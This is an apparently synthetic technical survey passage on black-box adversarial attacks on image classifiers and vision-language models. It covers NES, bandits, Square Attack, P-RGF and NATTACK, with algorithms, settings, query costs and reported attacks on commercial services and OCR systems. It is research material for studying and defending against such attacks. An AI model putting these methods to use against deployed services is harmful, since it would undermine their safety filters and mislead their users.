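Salman and colleagues had full access to the network, so they could use exact gradients when the value-based estimator proved too weak. An attacker who sends images to a commercial service and gets class scores back can't compute exact gradients. With this score-based access, the value-based estimator is the obvious remaining tool. Ilyas and colleagues made it work on images with 87 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, using 50 queries per step where Salman and colleagues had used up to 128 samples.

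An ordinary network is in one respect an easier target than a smoothed classifier, which has a fixed, fairly large $\sigma$ that makes the scores vary a lot from one noisy copy to the next. Against an ordinary network, the attacker can pick a tiny $\sigma$, cancel most of the irrelevant variation with mirrored noise, and take hundreds of steps instead of 20.

### The NES attack

Natural evolution strategies (NES) are a family of optimization methods that sample around a current guess and move the guess toward the samples that scored well. Ilyas and colleagues use a simple member of the family, with Gaussian noise of constant width, which is the same as the two-point estimator. In their targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class, and $f$ is the probability the network gives to that class. One step goes as follows.

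1. Draw 25 Gaussian noise vectors $u_i$ and query the network at $x_t+\sigma u_i$ and $x_t-\sigma u_i$, which makes 50 queries.
2. Compute the two-point estimate $\hat g$ from the 25 pairs of scores.
3. Blend $\hat g$ with the estimates from earlier steps (momentum), and take PGD's signed and projected step with the blend in place of the gradient.

The settings were $\sigma=0.001$, $\alpha=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, and the network was Inception v3, whose 299×299 colour input has 268,203 values. Each step therefore moves the adversarial point by about 5.2, but the noisy copies sampled before it lie only about 0.5 away, so the sampling is nearly pure exploitation.

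Ilyas and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, which is true for the gradient of the smoothed loss but generally not for the gradient of the loss itself. The two gradients are equal for a quadratic function, because averaging over Gaussian noise only adds a constant. For $f(x)=x^3$, the smoothed function is $x^3+3\sigma^2x$, so its slope at $x=0$ is $3\sigma^2$, while the true slope is zero. At $\sigma=0.001$, a bias of this kind hardly matters compared with the sampling error, which is about 100 times as long as the gradient.

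The sign step introduces a larger distortion. When noise dominates an estimate, the estimated sign at each pixel is nearly random, with a bias proportional to the true slope at that pixel. Averaged over many estimates, the sign step therefore moves the image roughly along the gradient, whereas a PGD step moves every pixel equally far.

### With full scores, one score and no scores

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet photographs with a randomly chosen target class for each.

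| What the network returns | Success rate | Median queries | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | 1,000 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | 1,000 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | 100 |

One commercial detector of explicit images charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400, and the median attack with full scores would have cost under $30.

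The basic attack needs the target class's probability from the start, when it is close to zero. Many services report only their top few classes, which at that point don't include the target. For these services, the attack starts from an image of the target class instead. It alternates between pulling the pixel values toward the clean input and raising the target's probability again, so that the target stays among the reported classes. The allowed distance from the clean input gradually shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05.

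When the network returns only labels, an attacker has no scores to compare. Ilyas and colleagues construct a score by querying the network with 50 slightly noisy copies of the image and counting how many still get the target label. A gradient estimate uses 50 of these scores, so it takes 2,500 queries, and the median attack uses enough queries for about a thousand estimates.

They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a public image-labelling service. It returned lists of labels that varied in length, with confidence scores that seemed to be neither probabilities nor the raw outputs behind them. Nobody outside Google had a full list of its classes. Starting from a photograph of a dog, with a budget of 0.1, they produced a picture that looks like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. "Snow" came third, at 84%. They give no success rate for this service.

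### How a nearly random direction adds up

With 25 directions in 268,203 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.01. The attack works because small gains add up over many steps.

The true gradient changes slowly during an attack. *Prior Convictions* followed NES attacks on 1,000 images and found a typical cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps. Estimates from neighbouring steps therefore measure nearly the same vector with independent errors, so combining them gives a better estimate. If the gradient did not change at all, combining all 5,775 directions from a median attack would give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.15 to the true gradient.

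Suppose also that all entries of the gradient have the same size. The combined estimate would then have the right sign for 56% of the pixel values, and on a linear loss a step along those signs would gain 12% of what the exact signs gain. (Equal entries are the unfavourable case. When some are larger, the estimate gets those right more often.)

Attacks not much better than this can fool ordinary networks. *Prior Convictions* tested single steps of size 0.05 in which a random 20% of the gradient signs were correct and the rest were chosen at random. Such a step achieves 20% of the full linear gain, and the network misclassified more than 60% of the images. The experiment counted any wrong label as a success, which is easier than causing a specific wrong label.

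Projection limits how much the steps can accumulate. At $\alpha=0.01$, five steps in the same direction take a pixel from its clean value to the edge of its budget, and clipping discards any further movement that way, so steps more than a few dozen back have little effect on the pixel's current value. With fresh, independent estimates and a constant step size, pixels would settle, on average, only about 3% of the budget away from their clean values in the right direction. Momentum avoids this limit by averaging estimates before taking the sign, and smaller steps let earlier estimates affect each pixel for longer. Ilyas and colleagues use momentum, and their code also adjusts the step size.

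### One pixel at a time

The main earlier attack of this kind was ZOO (zeroth-order optimization), which Chen and colleagues published in 2017. It estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, by querying the model slightly above and slightly below the current value. A full gradient for Inception v3 would take 536,406 queries, 46 times as many as the median NES attack uses in total. ZOO therefore updates only a few coordinates at a time, but it still needs hundreds of thousands of queries on ImageNet.

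Ilyas and colleagues estimate that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO. They did not compare the two directly because ZOO works with $\ell_2$ distances and NES with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and the choice of norm matters a good deal. Probing 25 random pixel values gives a vector whose expected squared cosine with the gradient is $25/d$, the same as for 25 Gaussian directions, so neither method gives more information about the gradient per query.

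Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, though, an attacker gains by moving every pixel, even with poor information about each. If the gradient entries are equal and do not change, the 5,775 pairs of queries in a median attack let one-at-a-time probing get 5,775 pixel values exactly right. It leaves the other values alone and achieves 2% of the full linear gain, compared with 12% for Gaussian noise. The gain grows in proportion to the number of queries for one-at-a-time probing and to its square root for Gaussian noise. Probing overtakes Gaussian noise only once the attacker has enough queries to probe about half the image.

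With unlimited queries and $\sigma$ near zero, both methods become PGD. Probing one coordinate at a time requires $d$ pairs of queries per step. Plain averaging over Gaussian directions is slower because the directions overlap. It takes about $49d$ directions, or 13 million for Inception v3, to reach a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true gradient. In practice, $\sigma$ can't be too small, because rounding error eventually hides the difference between two scores.

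### The choice of noise

The noise need not be Gaussian. Spall's simultaneous perturbation method (SPSA) moves each coordinate up or down by a constant amount, with a coin flip deciding the direction. Uesato and colleagues introduced it to adversarial attacks in 2018. Hayes compared Gaussian, coin-flip and uniform noise and found that the choice made little difference.

The choice of noise distribution matters little at small $\sigma$. The attacker then learns only $g\cdot u$ from a noise vector $u$. This is a sum of 268,203 independent terms, so it is close to Gaussian for any of these distributions as long as a few pixels don't dominate the gradient. The expected squared length of a one-direction estimate is $(d+2)\|g\|^2$ with Gaussian noise and $d\,\|g\|^2$ with coin flips, a difference of less than one part in 100,000.

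This holds for noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each coordinate, and only while the loss is nearly linear over the samples. Noise biased toward a likely gradient direction can do much better.

### Networks with jumps

Some defended networks are far from linear even over short distances. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, ran ZOO, NES and an attack of their own against 13 defences, after tuning the noise width and sample size for NES. These are some of the attack success rates:

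| Network | ZOO | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 99.3% | 96.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, thermometer encoding | 0% | 96.5% | 100% |
| The same with adversarial training | 0% | 42.3% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone | 16.9% | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| ImageNet, no defence | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, randomized input | 6.7% | 45.9% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet, pixel deflection | not run | 8.5% | 100% |

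Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of bits that record which thresholds it exceeds, so the network's output is a step function of the image. A small change to one pixel usually crosses no threshold, which would explain ZOO's result of zero. Adding noise to all 3,072 values at once nearly always crosses a few thresholds, which gives NES a signal. But that signal is unreliable, and Li and colleagues attribute the low NES figures elsewhere in the table to unstable estimates of this sort.

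NATTACK looks for a distribution of perturbed images instead of a single one. It draws samples from a Gaussian, passes each through a squashing function, and clips the result to the perturbation budget before the network evaluates it. The attack keeps shifting the Gaussian's mean toward the more successful samples until most draws are adversarial. For ImageNet, the Gaussian has only 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and interpolation enlarges each sample to full size.

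Li and colleagues say that their method does not depend on any estimate of the network's gradient. It still applies the value-based formula to the mean of the Gaussian, but the function being averaged now includes the clipping, and the noise is wider. Their $\sigma$ of 0.1 becomes at most 0.05 per pixel value after squashing. A typical budget is 0.031, so the samples range over the whole allowed region, whereas NES samples at $\sigma=0.001$ stay in a small part of it.

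They also added their changes to NES one at a time, on the network that combines thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Moving the clipping inside the average raised the success rate from 42.3% to 54.7%. Adding the squashing function raised it to 83.3%, and rescaling each batch of losses to mean zero and unit variance raised it to 90.9%. The full attack uses 300 queries per step for up to 600 steps. NATTACK was least successful against adversarial training alone, where it succeeded on 47.9% of images. An attack with full access to the network succeeded on 46.9%, so the low figure probably reflects real robustness.

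### Search without a gradient

Score-based attacks can also use random search, which doesn't require estimating a gradient. The attacker proposes a random change, queries the network once, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The shape of the noise matters more here because the sample is itself the step. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, found that Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces very large values, worked better than Gaussian noise for this type of search. They suggest that the best perturbations lie at the edge of the budget and that large jumps get there sooner. Their attacks, which add the same noise to every pixel of a square tile, reached 99.2% success on Inception v3 with an average of 630 queries when any wrong label counted as success.

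The best-known random search is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ from the clean value, and keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls relative to the highest score among the other classes. The squares start at 5% of the image area, about 50 pixels on a side for a 224×224 image, and shrink on a preset schedule.

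On 1,000 ImageNet images, with $\epsilon=0.05$ and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, and failed on at most 0.3% of images. Its median on VGG-16 was a single query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. For NES on Inception v3 with the same query limit, *Prior Convictions* reports an average of 1,735 queries and a failure rate of 22.2%. These averages understate the gap between the two attacks because they count only successful attacks, and NES failed on the harder images.

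Much of the advantage comes from the sampling distribution. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with the same number of randomly scattered pixels, with independent signs, the average number of queries needed to attack ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. Squares with independent signs took 153. They argue that squares work better because the first layer of these networks applies small square filters across the image, and for a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions. But even the scattered version beat Bandits, a gradient-estimating attack that builds on NES and averaged 727 queries on the same network. Random search uses one query per proposed change and keeps the change only if it helps, whereas NES uses 50 queries to choose a step and takes it whether or not it helps.

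Each square in Square Attack can flip a pixel from one edge of its budget to the other, so a flat or misleading local slope makes little difference. If the proposals were instead tiny and equally likely in every direction, the accepted ones would move the image along the gradient on average, and random search would be another slow gradient method. On an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, PGD left 36.0% of images correctly classified after 100 restarts, while one run of Square Attack left 2.4%.

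### Score-based attacks in 2025 and 2026

The list of standard attacks has changed little since then. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses six of them to steer an image generator: NES, a one-sided variant, Bandits, Square Attack, and two other searches that, like Square Attack, keep any change that improves the score. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the best attacks need only dozens of queries against an ordinary classifier. That paper and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) both propose defences that corrupt the scores.

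Research on the estimator itself has aimed to reduce its variance. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) show in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* that the one-sided estimator is identical to REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, applied to a task with a single move. The $f(x)$ that the estimator subtracts is then a baseline, and theory suggests that the average of recent scores is a better one. They also reuse queries from earlier steps. In an attack on a small network for handwritten digits, the new baseline cut the number of steps from 6,530 to 3,260 under one update rule, and adding reuse cut it to 1,100. Under a newer rule, the new baseline cut it from 2,330 to 1,240, and adding reuse cut it to 856.

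These gains may not carry over to the NES attack. Any constant baseline cancels in a mirrored pair, so a better baseline changes nothing. Reusing the last few batches of queries amounts to a moving average of the last few estimates, which is close to the momentum that NES already uses. Both have the drawback of pointing partly along old gradients. *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (2025) analyses momentum as a way to cancel estimation noise. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the averaged baseline and the reuse of queries to estimates of curvature.

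NES is still used to attack newer models, including those that take an image and produce text. Attackers can often reach these models only through an interface, and their goal may depend on the generated text, which gradients can't pass through. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives both as reasons for choosing NES. *AdvNav* (2026), which studies models that navigate buildings by following directions in everyday language, includes a baseline that uses NES to tune only the mean and standard deviation of added noise. Tuning two parameters instead of hundreds of thousands avoids the extra samples needed in high dimensions, but it also severely limits the changes an attacker can make to the image.

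*VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses NES to slow down captioning models. Its objective rewards long captions, a low probability of stopping, and less predictable words. On one standard set of photographs, captions grew by 52% to 128% across four models. An earlier attack with full access to the models did better on two of them and worse on the other two. The two probability terms are useful because they provide a smooth signal, while caption length changes in whole words and often stays the same after a small probe. On the model where the attack worked best, optimizing length alone lengthened captions by 64%, and adding the probability terms doubled that increase. Those terms require the 100 most likely words at every position, which is generous access for an outsider.

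In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attack DeepSeek-OCR, which reads a page and returns a string without probabilities. They score each string by its similarity to the original transcription and feed the scores to the two-point estimator. In a pilot on nine English pages, no attack reached the success threshold, a similarity of 0.05 or less. On a demonstration page outside the pilot, similarity fell to 0.057 as the model got stuck in a loop and its output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411.

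They stress that each step needs the same number of queries at any image size, but its accuracy depends on size. They used only four directions per step for 20 steps. On a page of a million pixels, all 80 directions together have a cosine similarity of about 0.005 with a constant gradient. The target also rounds pixel values to 8 bits and compresses the image before reading it, which can erase a small probe. The $\sigma$ of 0.001 that worked on Inception v3 is a quarter of one 8-bit level. A larger probe survives the rounding, but it measures the slope of a more heavily smoothed loss.

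## Sampling toward a direction already believed to be good

NES spreads its probes evenly over all directions, but an attacker can often guess roughly where the gradient points. One such guess is the gradient of a surrogate model, which the attacker can fully inspect and uses in place of the hidden target. This works because networks trained for the same task have gradients that partly agree. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) call the guessed direction a prior and bias the probes toward it by an adjustable amount, a method they name prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF).

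### How far to lean

Let $v$ be the prior, scaled to length 1. P-RGF samples around the current adversarial point, as NES does, but each probe direction has the form

$$u_i=\sqrt{\lambda}\,v+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $v$. The number $\lambda$ is the share of the probe's squared length that lies along the prior. An evenly spread probe has on average $1/d$ of its squared length along any given direction, so having no preference ($\kappa=0$) corresponds to $\lambda=1/d$. At $\lambda=0$ the probes avoid the prior altogether, and at $\lambda=1$ they all equal it.

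The length of the estimate doesn't matter, because the attack rescales it anyway. Cheng and colleagues therefore judge an estimator by the squared error left after the best possible rescaling. This is $(1-A)\|g\|^2$, where

$$A=\frac{(g\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\hat g)^2}{\|g\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2},$$

and $\sqrt A$ is roughly the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient.

To find $A$, take $\|g\|=1$, assume the loss is nearly linear over the samples, and write $\rho=v\cdot g$ for the prior's cosine with the gradient. Each probe contributes $(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i$ to the estimate. The average inner product of this contribution with $g$ is

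$$m=\mathbb{E}\,(g\cdot u_i)^2=\lambda\rho^2+\frac{(1-\lambda)(1-\rho^2)}{d-1},$$

because $1-\rho^2$ of the gradient's squared length lies outside the prior and $r_i$ picks up $1/(d-1)$ of that on average. Since probes have length 1, $m$ is also the expected squared length of a contribution. The mean contribution has squared length

$$n=\lambda^2\rho^2+\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{d-1}\right)^2(1-\rho^2).$$

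Averaging $q$ independent probes keeps the mean and divides the variance by $q$, so

$$A(\lambda)=\frac{m^2}{m/q+(1-1/q)\,n}.$$

At $\lambda=1/d$ this is $q/(d+q-1)$, almost the same as for Gaussian probes. At $\lambda=1$ it is $\rho^2$, since the estimate is then just the prior, however many queries the attacker makes. The $\lambda$ that maximizes $A$ is

$$\lambda^*=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \rho^2\le\dfrac{1}{d+2q-2},\\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\rho^2)\,(\rho^2(d+2q-2)-1)}{2\rho^2dq-\rho^4d(d+2q-2)-1} & \text{in between},\\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \rho^2\ge\dfrac{2q-1}{d+2q-2}.\end{cases}$$

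For a 224×224 image and 50 probes, the two boundaries are at cosines of 0.0026 and 0.026. Below 0.0026, the prior is no better than a random direction, and the attacker should ignore it and search elsewhere. Above 0.026, the attacker should follow the prior without probing.

Even when the prior's cosine with the true gradient is only 0.1, mixing in P-RGF's random directions helps only if the attacker uses more than 760 probes per step. It takes about 1,500 isotropic probes (equally likely in every direction) to match the prior on their own, since that is when $q/(d+q-1)=0.01$. When $\lambda^*=1$ at every step, the attack is ordinary PGD on the surrogate, and it is PGD on the target only if the two gradients have the same direction.

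### Accepting a bias

The estimate's mean is the gradient multiplied by the probes' covariance, so sampling probes preferentially along the prior direction biases the estimate toward that direction. Gradient averaging does not have this bias at small $\sigma$.

*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* derives the smallest possible variance for probes with no tilt. This implies that $A$ can't exceed $q/(d+q-1)$ for any such distribution if the probes are independent. With 50 probes on a 224×224 image, at least 99.97% of the squared error remains, nearly all of it variance. Following a prior whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.1 leaves 99%, all of it bias. Squared error counts bias and variance equally, so the biased estimate is better by that measure.

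Over many steps, independent sampling errors partly cancel, while a surrogate that is wrong in the same way at every step keeps pushing the image in the same wrong direction. If the gradient stayed constant, averaging 30 steps of 50 isotropic probes would give an estimate as accurate as a prior with cosine similarity 0.1 to the gradient. A rule that minimizes the error of each step separately therefore tends to give the prior too much weight in a long attack.

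### What a misleading prior costs

A prior that points directly opposite the gradient does no harm, because the attacker can detect this and reverse it. The least useful prior is perpendicular to the gradient and, with a fixed $\lambda$, wastes a share $\lambda$ of the probes. The table gives the approximate cosine between the estimate and the gradient for a 224×224 image and 50 probes, where isotropic probing gives 0.018. The last column is for a different design, which uses one extra query on the prior itself.

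| Cosine of the prior | Result with λ = 0.5 | Best λ | Result with best λ | Prior as a separate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.102 |

With $\lambda=0.5$, a prior slightly aligned with the gradient makes the estimate worse than a prior perpendicular to it does. Moving along a perpendicular prior doesn't change the loss, so the prior drops out of the estimate. At cosine 0.01, moving along the prior changes the loss just enough that the estimate points almost entirely along the prior.

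Choosing $\lambda$ well requires knowing $\rho$, and the attacker can estimate this cheaply because it is a single number. The slope along the prior, $v\cdot g$, takes one query at $x+\sigma v$ in addition to the query at $x$ that the one-sided estimator needs anyway. For the length of the gradient, the attacker measures the slope along $S$ random unit vectors $w_s$. Each squared slope averages $\|g\|^2/d$, so

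$$\|g\|\approx\sqrt{\frac dS\sum_{s=1}^S (w_s\cdot g)^2}.$$

Cheng and colleagues use $S=10$, which gives an error of around 22% in any number of dimensions, and repeat the measurement only every tenth step because the length changes slowly.

They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, counting any wrong label as a success, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate and an $\ell_2$ budget of $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$. That budget allows a typical change of about 8 levels out of 255 per pixel value. These are the average numbers of queries in successful attacks:

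| Probes | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| λ fixed at 0.5 | 1,119 | 710 | 635 |
| λ fixed at 0.05 | 1,021 | 624 | 511 |
| λ recalculated at each step | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Isotropic, averaged with the prior | 735 | 320 | 250 |

Success rates in this table were all between 96.5% and 99.8%. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5 lowered the success rate on Inception v3 from 94.4% to 85.4% without saving any queries. The recalculated $\lambda$ kept the rate at 93.8% and cut the queries from 1,565 to 979.

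The best $\lambda$ fell during an attack. The surrogate's gradient was most useful at the start and agreed less with the target's as the attack changed the image. This decline explains part of the advantage of varying $\lambda$ over using any fixed value.

### Giving the prior its own probe

The last row of the table comes from a simpler method in the appendix of the same paper. It estimates the gradient with isotropic probes and then takes a weighted average of the estimate and the prior. The best weights are roughly proportional to each direction's cosine with the true gradient. Since the two directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared cosine of this average with the true gradient is roughly the sum of their squared cosines.

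P-RGF usually gains less because each of its probes mixes the prior with a random direction. Each measured slope therefore includes a term $\sqrt\lambda\,\rho$ from the prior, and the estimator multiplies this term by the whole probe, including its random part $r_i$. The product of the prior's slope and an unrelated random direction is pure noise, which measuring the prior separately avoids.

The averaging method also saves queries by skipping the random probes whenever the prior's cosine is at least 71% of what those probes would reach. P-RGF has a stricter rule for skipping them, which may explain part of the averaging method's small lead in the table. The lead was larger against a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, where averaging succeeded on 72.8% of images, P-RGF on 60.4% and isotropic probing on 19.5%.

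Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, supply theory for the separate probe. They make the prior and the $q$ random directions perpendicular to each other, measure the slope along each, and add up the results. This gives an expected squared cosine of

$$\rho^2+\frac{q}{d-1}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

which is never below $q/d$, the value for $q$ orthogonal random probes without a prior. They also prove, for smooth convex functions, that the speed of convergence depends on this squared cosine. A bad prior therefore costs one query per step and nothing else.

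The main example uses the previous step's gradient estimate as the prior, so it needs no surrogate model. Suppose successive gradients have a cosine of 0.9, as *Prior Convictions* measured, and the change between them is unrelated to the estimate. The previous estimate then keeps 81% of its squared cosine with the true gradient, and the squared cosine given by the formula settles at about $5.3\,q/d$. Reusing the last estimate therefore gives about the same accuracy as using five times as many probes.

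### The bandit attack

The attack in *Prior Convictions* had already used its own running estimate of the gradient as a prior, updating it at each step instead of starting afresh. The attack is named after bandit optimization, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only how well that action did. Here the action is a guess $v$ at the gradient, and the reward is the slope of the loss along $v$.

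1. Draw a Gaussian vector $u$ with a length of about 1, and form the two directions $v+\gamma u$ and $v-\gamma u$.
2. Query the model a short distance from the current adversarial point along each of them.
3. Shift $v$ toward whichever direction gave the higher loss, by an amount proportional to the difference.
4. Move the image along $v$ and project it back into the allowed region.

The exploration parameter $\gamma$ sets how far the two directions depart from the current guess. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry used grid search to choose values of 1.0 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 0.01 for $\ell_2$ attacks.

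On a nearly linear loss, the guess $v$ contributes equally to both queries and cancels from their difference. Dividing by $\gamma$, as the update does, removes $\gamma$ as well. What remains is the ordinary two-point estimate along $u$, so under $\ell_2$, where the update is plain addition, $v$ is a running sum of isotropic estimates. These probes lean toward the guess without biasing the estimate toward it, unlike P-RGF's. The bias comes from the age of the older estimates in the sum, and $\gamma$ matters only through curvature and rounding error. (For $\ell_\infty$, a multiplicative update keeps every entry of $v$ between −1 and 1.)

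Carrying $v$ from step to step is called the temporal prior. The tiling prior is based on the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar gradients. The attack gives every 6×6 block of pixels a single value per colour channel, which reduces the dimension of the search on Inception v3 from 268,203 to about 7,500, but it can no longer find detail in the gradient finer than a block.

Tiling is worthwhile surprisingly often. If a share $s$ of the gradient's squared length survives averaging within tiles, tiling raises the squared cosine from $q$ probes from about $q/d$ to about $36\,sq/d$. It therefore helps whenever $s$ exceeds 1/36, which corresponds to a cosine of 1/6 between the tiled gradient and the true one. For a gradient with no spatial pattern, $s$ would average exactly 1/36, and it is much larger for gradients of image classifiers.

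The comparison with NES used 10,000 ImageNet images, Inception v3 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The last column averages only over images on which NES also succeeded.

| Attack | Norm | Failure rate | Average queries | On images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | $\ell_\infty$ | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Temporal prior | $\ell_\infty$ | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Both priors | $\ell_\infty$ | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
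| NES | $\ell_2$ | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| Temporal prior | $\ell_2$ | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| Both priors | $\ell_2$ | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

Under $\ell_2$, tiling accounts for most of the improvement. But on VGG-16 under $\ell_2$, the attack failed more often than NES (on 17.2% of images versus 11.6%), with settings tuned for Inception v3.

A surrogate's gradient adds information that neither of these priors contains. In the $\ell_2$ tests of Cheng and colleagues, the bandit attack with both priors averaged 874 queries on Inception v3 and 512 on ResNet-50, while P-RGF with tiling averaged 649 and 232. With tiling, P-RGF also overtook the averaging method on the randomizing defence, succeeding on 82.3% of images compared with 77.4%.

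### Stretching the cloud of samples

A prior need not be a single direction. Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, take the subspace spanned by the last $k$ surrogate gradients and stretch a Gaussian along it. With $U$ as an orthonormal basis of the subspace, the samples have a covariance proportional to

$$\frac{a}{d}\,I+\frac{1-a}{k}\,UU^\top.$$

At $a=1$ the sampling is isotropic, and at $a=0$ all samples lie in the subspace. Maheswaranathan and colleagues developed the method independently of P-RGF, for training problems in which the exact gradient is unavailable or requires too much computation.

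They found that with one mirrored pair per step, the best $a$ is almost always 0 or 1. A mixture is best only if the cosine between the gradient and the subspace lies between $\sqrt{k/d}$ and $\sqrt{(k+4)/(d+4)}$. For one surrogate gradient on a 224×224 image, that range is 0.0026 to 0.0058. P-RGF's formula is consistent with this, since its middle regime disappears when $q=1$. In practice they set $a=1/2$ because the cosine is usually unknown, and they left estimating it during the run to future work. This choice wastes about half the probes if the subspace is useless.

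A learned covariance can replace the surrogate. Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020), in *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, treat the gradient as a random draw from a Gaussian in which nearby pixels are correlated. The full covariance of a 224×224 image has more than 22 billion entries, so they assume the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative positions. This leaves three or four numbers to fit, for which 10 queries on each of 10 other images are enough. Under this assumption, the directions of greatest variance are waves across the image, and the attack probes along those with the lowest frequencies.

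It then estimates the gradient by regression instead of averaging. Let the rows of $X$ be the probes, $y$ the measured changes in loss, $\Sigma$ the learned covariance and $\tau^2$ the assumed variance of measurement errors. The estimate is the mean of all gradients consistent with the measurements, weighted by their probability:

$$\hat g=\Sigma X^\top\left(X\Sigma X^\top+\tau^2I\right)^{-1}y.$$

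Plain averaging would multiply the gradient by the covariance of the probes. Regression accounts for which directions the attacker probed, so uneven probing does not itself bias the estimate, though the estimate is still biased toward gradients that are likely under the model.

The attack takes a single signed step of full size. With at most 1,000 queries per image on a VGG-16 network and $\epsilon=0.05$, it succeeded on 95.2% of images with an average of 57 queries. NES reached 72.5% with 453 queries, and the bandit attack 85.8% with 141. Replacing the Gaussian probes in NES with waves raised its success rate to 84.4%. A combinatorial search that estimates no gradient succeeded on 99.1% of images but used 165 queries.

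On handwritten digits, the attack outperformed FGSM, which used the exact gradient, after about 75 queries. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to the information from other images. But greater accuracy can't be the reason, because a perfect estimate of the gradient at the clean input would only reproduce FGSM. More likely, slopes measured over a wide distance along smooth patterns are more useful for choosing a full-sized step than the exact gradient at its starting point.

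In *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) keep the probes isotropic, then rescale the estimate according to how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each direction.

### Aligned probes in 2025 and 2026

Recent theory comes mainly from people who train large language models without backpropagation to save memory. They estimate the gradient with respect to the model's weights, but they use the same estimators.

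*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* shows that alignment is possible without bias. Its probes all have the same absolute slope, $|g\cdot u|$, and vary freely in the other directions, with a covariance that is still a multiple of the identity. The estimate's component along the gradient is always exact, up to a known scale, and all the error is perpendicular to the gradient. The total error is no smaller than with isotropic probes of fixed length, so the limit of $q/(d+q-1)$ still applies.

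Building such probes requires the gradient, so the practical version uses half of its queries for an ordinary estimate and aligns the rest to that. On a 16-dimensional quadratic function, it beat isotropic probing once the batch exceeded 32. An attacker with 50 queries on a 224×224 image would align the second half to an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.013. The method also did best in fine-tuning a language model with 1.3 billion weights using two probes per step. The reason for that gain is unclear, because a single ordinary probe gives almost no information about a gradient of that size.

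Parfenov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling*, accept a biased gradient estimate. They draw probes from a narrow Gaussian around a mean direction and adjust the mean to raise the expected squared cosine between the probes and the gradient. They prove that this expected value can grow from about $1/d$ to a constant, and that the method then converges at a rate with no explicit dependence on $d$.

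The convergence proof depends heavily on its assumptions. It updates the mean with the exact derivative of the expected squared cosine, which an attacker can't compute, and it starts from a mean aligned with the true gradient. The permitted step size also shrinks with the square of the initial cosine. For a random starting direction that square is about $1/d$, so the result still depends on the dimension through the step size. The mean also can't start at zero, because the derivative there is zero and the update would leave the mean unchanged.

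The practical algorithm draws five probes, keeps the one that lowers the training loss most, and updates the mean from all five. For the same number of model evaluations, it raised accuracy on a sentiment task from 85.4% to 91.6% when training small add-on matrices in a language model, and from 92.8% to 93.5% when training all the weights. Faster updates to the mean improved accuracy up to a point, which suggests that the learned direction contributes to the gain, although picking the best of five probes would help even with a fixed mean.

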